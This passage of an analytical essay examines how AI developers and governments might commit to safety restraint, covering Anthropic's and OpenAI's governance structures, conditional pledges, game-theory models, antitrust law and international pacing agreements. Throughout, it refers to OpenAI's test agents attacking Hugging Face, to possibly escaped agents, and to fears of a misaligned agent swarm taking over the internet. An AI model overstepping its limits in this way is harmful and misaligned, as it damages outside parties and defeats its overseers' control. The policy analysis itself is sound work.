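Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that access alone won't change a company's conduct. She would add standards for measuring danger, a way of telling outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. Without them, she fears a "checkbox exercise". INPO complained about Peach Bottom for years and was ignored, which suggests that she is right about the duty to fix problems.

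AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After the attack on Hugging Face, the four nonprofits sued four other developers as well as OpenAI. But a careful company can also gain from a careless rival's disgrace by offering itself as the safer choice, which a nuclear company could hardly do after Three Mile Island. An industry body will be much easier to build if an accident at one company drives customers away from all of them than if customers switch to a rival.

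### Tying a company's own hands

A company that can't rely on its rivals or the law can still try to bind itself by giving some of its power to people who wouldn't profit if it broke its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, in different ways.

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees choose their own successors and elect directors using special shares held by the trust. The trust gained the right to elect more of the board over time, and it elects a majority, according to Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share offering. Trustees may not directly own shares in the company, which makes them less likely to put a quick release ahead of safety. If the directors they chose did so, the trustees could replace them.

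The trust sets who chooses Anthropic's directors but doesn't commit the company to any particular action. The directors can drop a promise if they think that would serve the mission better. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even though the trust was already in place.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. Anthropic said when it announced the trust that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter its powers without the trustees' consent. The new filing sets no end date for the trust's powers but still allows amendment. Fortune reported in October that the filing also gives one share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, 50.1% of the vote on almost everything other than the trust's directors. This protects the founders from impatient investors but requires outsiders to trust them. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company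 itself and certain long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms, but it gave no such right to the public, which the trust is supposed to benefit.

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company with capped profits to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would get the rest. The charity's board had legal control of the company. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode shows that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff will leave with him. It doesn't show what would happen if a board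 tried to enforce a particular safety promise, because OpenAI's board wasn't doing that.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised and abolished the cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the charity's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. American law makes attorneys general responsible for seeing that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, so they had legal standing to enforce OpenAI's commitment, which nobody has for most AI commitments.

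The attorneys general obtained terms from OpenAI. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders would earn. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to how it is governed.

The Foundation's board could still weaken these arrangements. At the time of the reorganisation, nearly all of its members also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people run the company and decide whether to restrain it. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who served only on its own board, including the head of the safety committee. This is an improvement, but the other directors could easily outvote them.

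The attorneys general are a stronger check because OpenAI can't appoint or dismiss them. Rob Bonta, who negotiated California's terms, is already suing the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack, though mainly on grounds other than those terms. If OpenAI's safety committee lost its power to stop a release, he or his successor could also sue over that. Nobody outside Anthropic has an equivalent right to defend its trust.

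## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A company that commits to restraint still has to compete with companies that haven't. It could instead make a conditional commitment, promising restraint only if its rivals accept the same limits. If this worked, competition would no longer reward a company for breaking its promise, and the first premise of the sceptical argument would no longer hold.

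In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two companies get 3 each if both test their models and 2 each if neither does. If only one tests, it gets 1 and its rival gets 5. Suppose each company can sign a pledge to test its models, which a court will enforce only if both companies sign. If both sign, both test and get 3. If only one signs, the pledge has no effect, so neither tests and both get 2. A company therefore loses nothing by signing, and gains if its rival signs too.

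This assumes that the court finds every breach. If a rival can sign and then secretly skip its tests, an honest company that signs may end up with 1. As in the assurance game, signing then pays only if the rival is more likely than not to keep its word. A conditional promise protects a company from rivals that openly refuse to join, but not from rivals that join and cheat.

### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

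In the introduction to the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains why it no longer promises to pause whatever its rivals do. Its argument has five steps:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all developers do, not just one.
2. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
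4. So pausing alone could make the world less safe.
5. So a careful developer shouldn't promise to pause regardless of its rivals.

The first step is true, but a single developer can still create much of the risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of the way OpenAI ran its own tests, and no other company's caution could have prevented that. The argument works better for dangers that any developer's model could create. If Anthropic withdrew a model that helped people make biological weapons, a terrorist could switch to a careless rival's model.

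The second step assumes that a pause wouldn't affect what rivals do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have spurred others to tackle the collective problem. A company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that only publishes a warning. Its rivals' employees and customers might also ask why those companies weren't pausing. Anthropic has a reasonable reply, quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider public deliberation that is missing. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because no leading developer has tried a long pause.

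The claim about safety research is weaker. A company that stops training more powerful models can still study the ones it has. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A company would probably lose its income and influence if it paused for years, but it could continue most of its safety research during a pause of a few months.

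The most serious problem is that every company can make the same argument. Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right. The argument also justifies keeping up with rivals more than leading them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that a leading company can raise the standards of others more effectively, but he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

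Under its own rules, if Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against unconditional promises. A developer that keeps going only because of its rivals can promise to pause if they pause too.

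### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

Anthropic makes three such promises in an appendix to the policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
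| Its competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs overall |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

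None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation its argument is about. Its promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

The promise about being in the lead applies only while Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic were six months ahead, it might spend up to six months making its model safer and then resume development. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model does much the same without having promised anything. But a real company might prefer to use the time to get further ahead, and the promise rules that out.

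Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. If the evidence about its competitors is unclear, it has no duty to delay. Its October 2024 rule, by contrast, required stricter safeguards if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold. An outsider would also find it very hard to prove that Anthropic had broken one of the new promises without knowing what the company had learned about its rivals' unreleased models.

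These promises may already matter, because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its research threshold, based partly on what it expected from future models. If it is about to develop a highly capable model, its beliefs about its competitors mostly determine whether it has to delay. The appendix doesn't require it to publish its conclusion. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

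### Matching high standards and low ones

A promise to match a rival doesn't settle how much care is enough. Suppose two companies each promise to test their models for at least as long as the other does. If both start at ten weeks, they can stay there without breaking their promises, and the same is true if both start at two.

When one company starts at ten weeks and the other at two, both end up at two if the careful company may relax when its rival is careless, but at ten if the careless company has to catch up.

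Under its old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's clause about rivals resembles Anthropic's old policy in this respect. The starting point matters because companies know little about each other. A company that can't tell what its rivals are doing has to keep strong safeguards if it started with them, but doesn't have to add them if it didn't. With perfect information, the two approaches might lead to the same safeguards.

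Companies can also wait for each other indefinitely. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep their word by doing nothing. Governments often avoid this by agreeing that a treaty will take effect once enough of them have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, took effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, so no country had to be the first to accept its duties. AI developers could sign a pledge that takes effect for all of them once the last of the leading companies signs.

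### A model of voluntary pledges

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, asked whether it is better to punish all risky development or only companies that break a promise to be careful. In their model, two companies race for a prize of 10,000 that takes a careful company about 100 rounds to reach. A careless company moves 1.5 times as fast and avoids the small cost of precautions, but may lose everything it has won in a disaster.

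The companies also earn a little in each round. The table leaves out these earnings and shows how much of the prize a company can expect per round.

| Risk of disaster for a careless company | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival | Careful against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

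When the risk is 20%, both companies do better if both are careless. When it is 60%, both would do better if both were careful, but each gains by being careless whatever the other does. When it is 90%, a company no longer gains by being careless if its rival is careful.

Let *s* be the speed of a careless company and *r* the risk of disaster. Two careless companies do better than two careful ones when *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% in this example. The model also assumes that companies copy whoever is doing well, so care tends to spread if it earns more than carelessness against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. This happens when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, companies would be better off if they were all careful, but they tend to become careless.

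Han and colleagues then let companies pledge to be careful before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, and companies that refuse can take risks without punishment. A company can follow one of five strategies:

- pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a rival that breaks it
- pledge and keep the pledge, but leave punishment to others
- pledge and then cheat
- refuse to pledge and be careless
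- refuse to pledge but be careful anyway

Punishment slows both the cheat and the company that imposes it. In one version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the cheat. In another, the punisher loses all its speed.

Punishing only broken pledges worked better than punishing all risk-taking in two situations. When the risk was low and punishers gave up little, punishing all risk-taking made companies careful even though they would have been better off moving fast. With voluntary pledges, most companies refused to pledge and openly took risks. When the risk was in the middle range and punishers gave up a lot, punishing all risk-taking left a lot of careless development, which pledges reduced. When the risk was high, companies were careful under either system. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing,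 although a weaker penalty was less effective in the middle range.

The pledges worked largely because they were conditional. A company willing to pledge would be careless if its rival refused, so the rival couldn't take advantage of its caution. At a 60% risk, two companies that pledged and kept their word would get 50 each, compared with 30 each if both refused.

This is good support for punishing broken promises, but much weaker support for letting companies choose whether to make them. The model includes only the two companies' gains and losses, and in it a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. If an AI disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, a risk that suited both companies could still be far too high for everyone else. If one company refused to commit, the harm would also be greater than it looks, because the willing company would become careless too.

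The claim that regulators wouldn't have to know a technology's level of risk also calls for caution. In the model, companies learn which strategy works by copying successful ones over many races. Real developers have to decide whether to pledge based on how risky they believe the technology is, and a company that underestimates the risk will refuse.

### The calls to slow down

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI may become able to design its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 the company said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead). This is a prediction rather than a promise, but it fits an assurance game, in which a company prefers to hold back if it can be sure that its rivals will too. In the same week, OpenAI argued that democratic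 governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

More calls followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, including "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of leading developers. In a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, which people can support without thinking it should slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman went a little further, saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society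 time to adapt.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk welcomed it.

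Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

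His plan has three parts, which ask different things of companies and governments:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives an outside team the kind of access its own employees have, so that the team can check whether it keeps its commitments. Governments should make this compulsory.
- Coordination among democracies. Developers agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances without checks. Governments help them to do so legally.
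- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic promised to do the first part whatever its rivals did, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. The promise is useful but doesn't require either company to slow down. The promises that would slow them down still depend on what others do. As ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out, the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Embedded evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier by telling each company whether its rivals were keeping to the agreement.

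In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A common speed limit would tend to keep the companies in their current order, which benefits Anthropic. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the limit, but it doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also supported the idea.

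In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would make developers assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Williams and Freund had complained after February's revision that Anthropic wasn't pressing for regulation as hard as its own argument implied it should. The new proposal partly answers that complaint. Amodei also wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". This makes Anthropic's June statement that it would join a pause less impressive, since a company risks little by saying so if it doesn't think a pause can happen.

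### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

American competition law may prevent companies from making the agreement that Amodei wants. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

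The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which works as follows:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others.
3. The others stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

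If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement, so the legal risk is low. A formal agreement to stop carries the most risk. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor that decides when they must pause. Felstead thinks these contracts would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

Precise terms, inspections and penalties make a joint pause easier to enforce, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. The companies might not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy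 of the Sherman Act. A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. One lawsuit already accuses several AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of such cases could also deter companies from milder forms of cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly be beneficial.

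There are three main proposals for changing this. The Justice Department and the FTC could state in published guidance that they will judge sincere safety cooperation by the rule of reason. Congress could protect such cooperation by law, perhaps copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, as an article in Lawfare suggests. Or Congress could require developers to stop when their models reach certain thresholds. A company that obeyed such a law wouldn't be conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this third option the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

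Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to limit output together could also raise prices or keep out newcomers. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Competition law doesn't excuse everything companies fail to do. Altman accepted that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to deal with safety. Each company can admit evaluators, delay a dangerous model or publish its test results without its rivals' agreement, and needs legal protection mainly for a promise that binds them all.

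### The United States and China

American companies might still refuse to slow down together for fear that Chinese developers would overtake them. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone also applies to countries. If the United States paused while China didn't, less careful Chinese developers might set the pace. The Chinese government can make the same argument about American developers.

Amodei described three agreements that the two governments might reach, from the easiest to the hardest. They could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. Or they could limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He thought the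 governments would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer.

Another advantage of a speed limit over a pause is that a country gains less by cheating. Suppose one country secretly develops AI at full speed for six months before the other finds out. It gains six months of progress on its rival if they had agreed to stop completely, but only three if they had agreed to go at half speed.

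However, a speed limit is much harder to check. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is running, but they can't easily measure how fast AI is improving. Even METR, with its deep access to Anthropic, could only estimate a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A Chinese inspector would probably get far less access. Missiles were easier to limit because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite.

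The two countries have barely begun. In September 2026, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Chinese government may well suspect that the Americans want a speed limit to preserve their lead. Brookings, an American think tank, says the two governments need to settle questions about export controls, open models and China's access to American models. They also have to send the right people to talks. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

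### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring more countries into an agreement. On 30 November 2026 its Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
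2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks would be easiest to enforce, because an outsider can tell whether a country has a reporting law and lets inspectors in. The other two are aims, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI does what people want. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, plans to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The proposal doesn't mention penalties for countries that break the compact, and G20 agreements generally aren't legally binding.

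Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China. The other members could agree on testing without them, but the agreement wouldn't cover most leading developers. Britain is waiting for an agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments wait too, they could all support the compact in principle while none of them regulates anything. A British law could at least require developers that sell their models in Britain to admit inspectors, whatever other countries did.

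### What each side would have to know

Before a company or a country can safely make its restraint depend on a rival's, it needs the answers to four questions.

| Question | How companies could find out | How countries could find out |
|---|---|---|
| What can the rival's best models already do, including those it hasn't released? | Embedded evaluators test them | Shared test results, but each country could hide models |
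| Is the rival keeping to the limit? | Evaluators check its training runs and computing records | Chip registers and inspections of data centres |
| How far ahead could the rival get before anyone noticed? | Evaluators report quickly | Regular inspections and intelligence agencies |
| Was a suspicious event a breach or an accident? | A joint investigation | The incident hotline, followed by evidence |

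If two companies agree to stop developing more capable models while one is secretly six months ahead, the agreement preserves that company's lead. A company that believes its rival is hiding a better model therefore has a reason to refuse, even if it would be willing to stop on equal terms.

Rivals also don't want to reveal to each other how they train their models, and they wouldn't have to if evaluators told the other signatories only whether a company had stayed within the agreed limit. Both the rivals and the inspected company would need to trust the evaluators, so no company should be able to choose its own evaluators or edit what they report. Countries could share control of an inspectorate, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do.

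Accidents could be the hardest test of an agreement between countries. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, China might reasonably conclude that the United States had attacked it. The Americans could explain over the hotline, but they might not yet know what had happened, and China could not check their explanation without seeing the agents' records.
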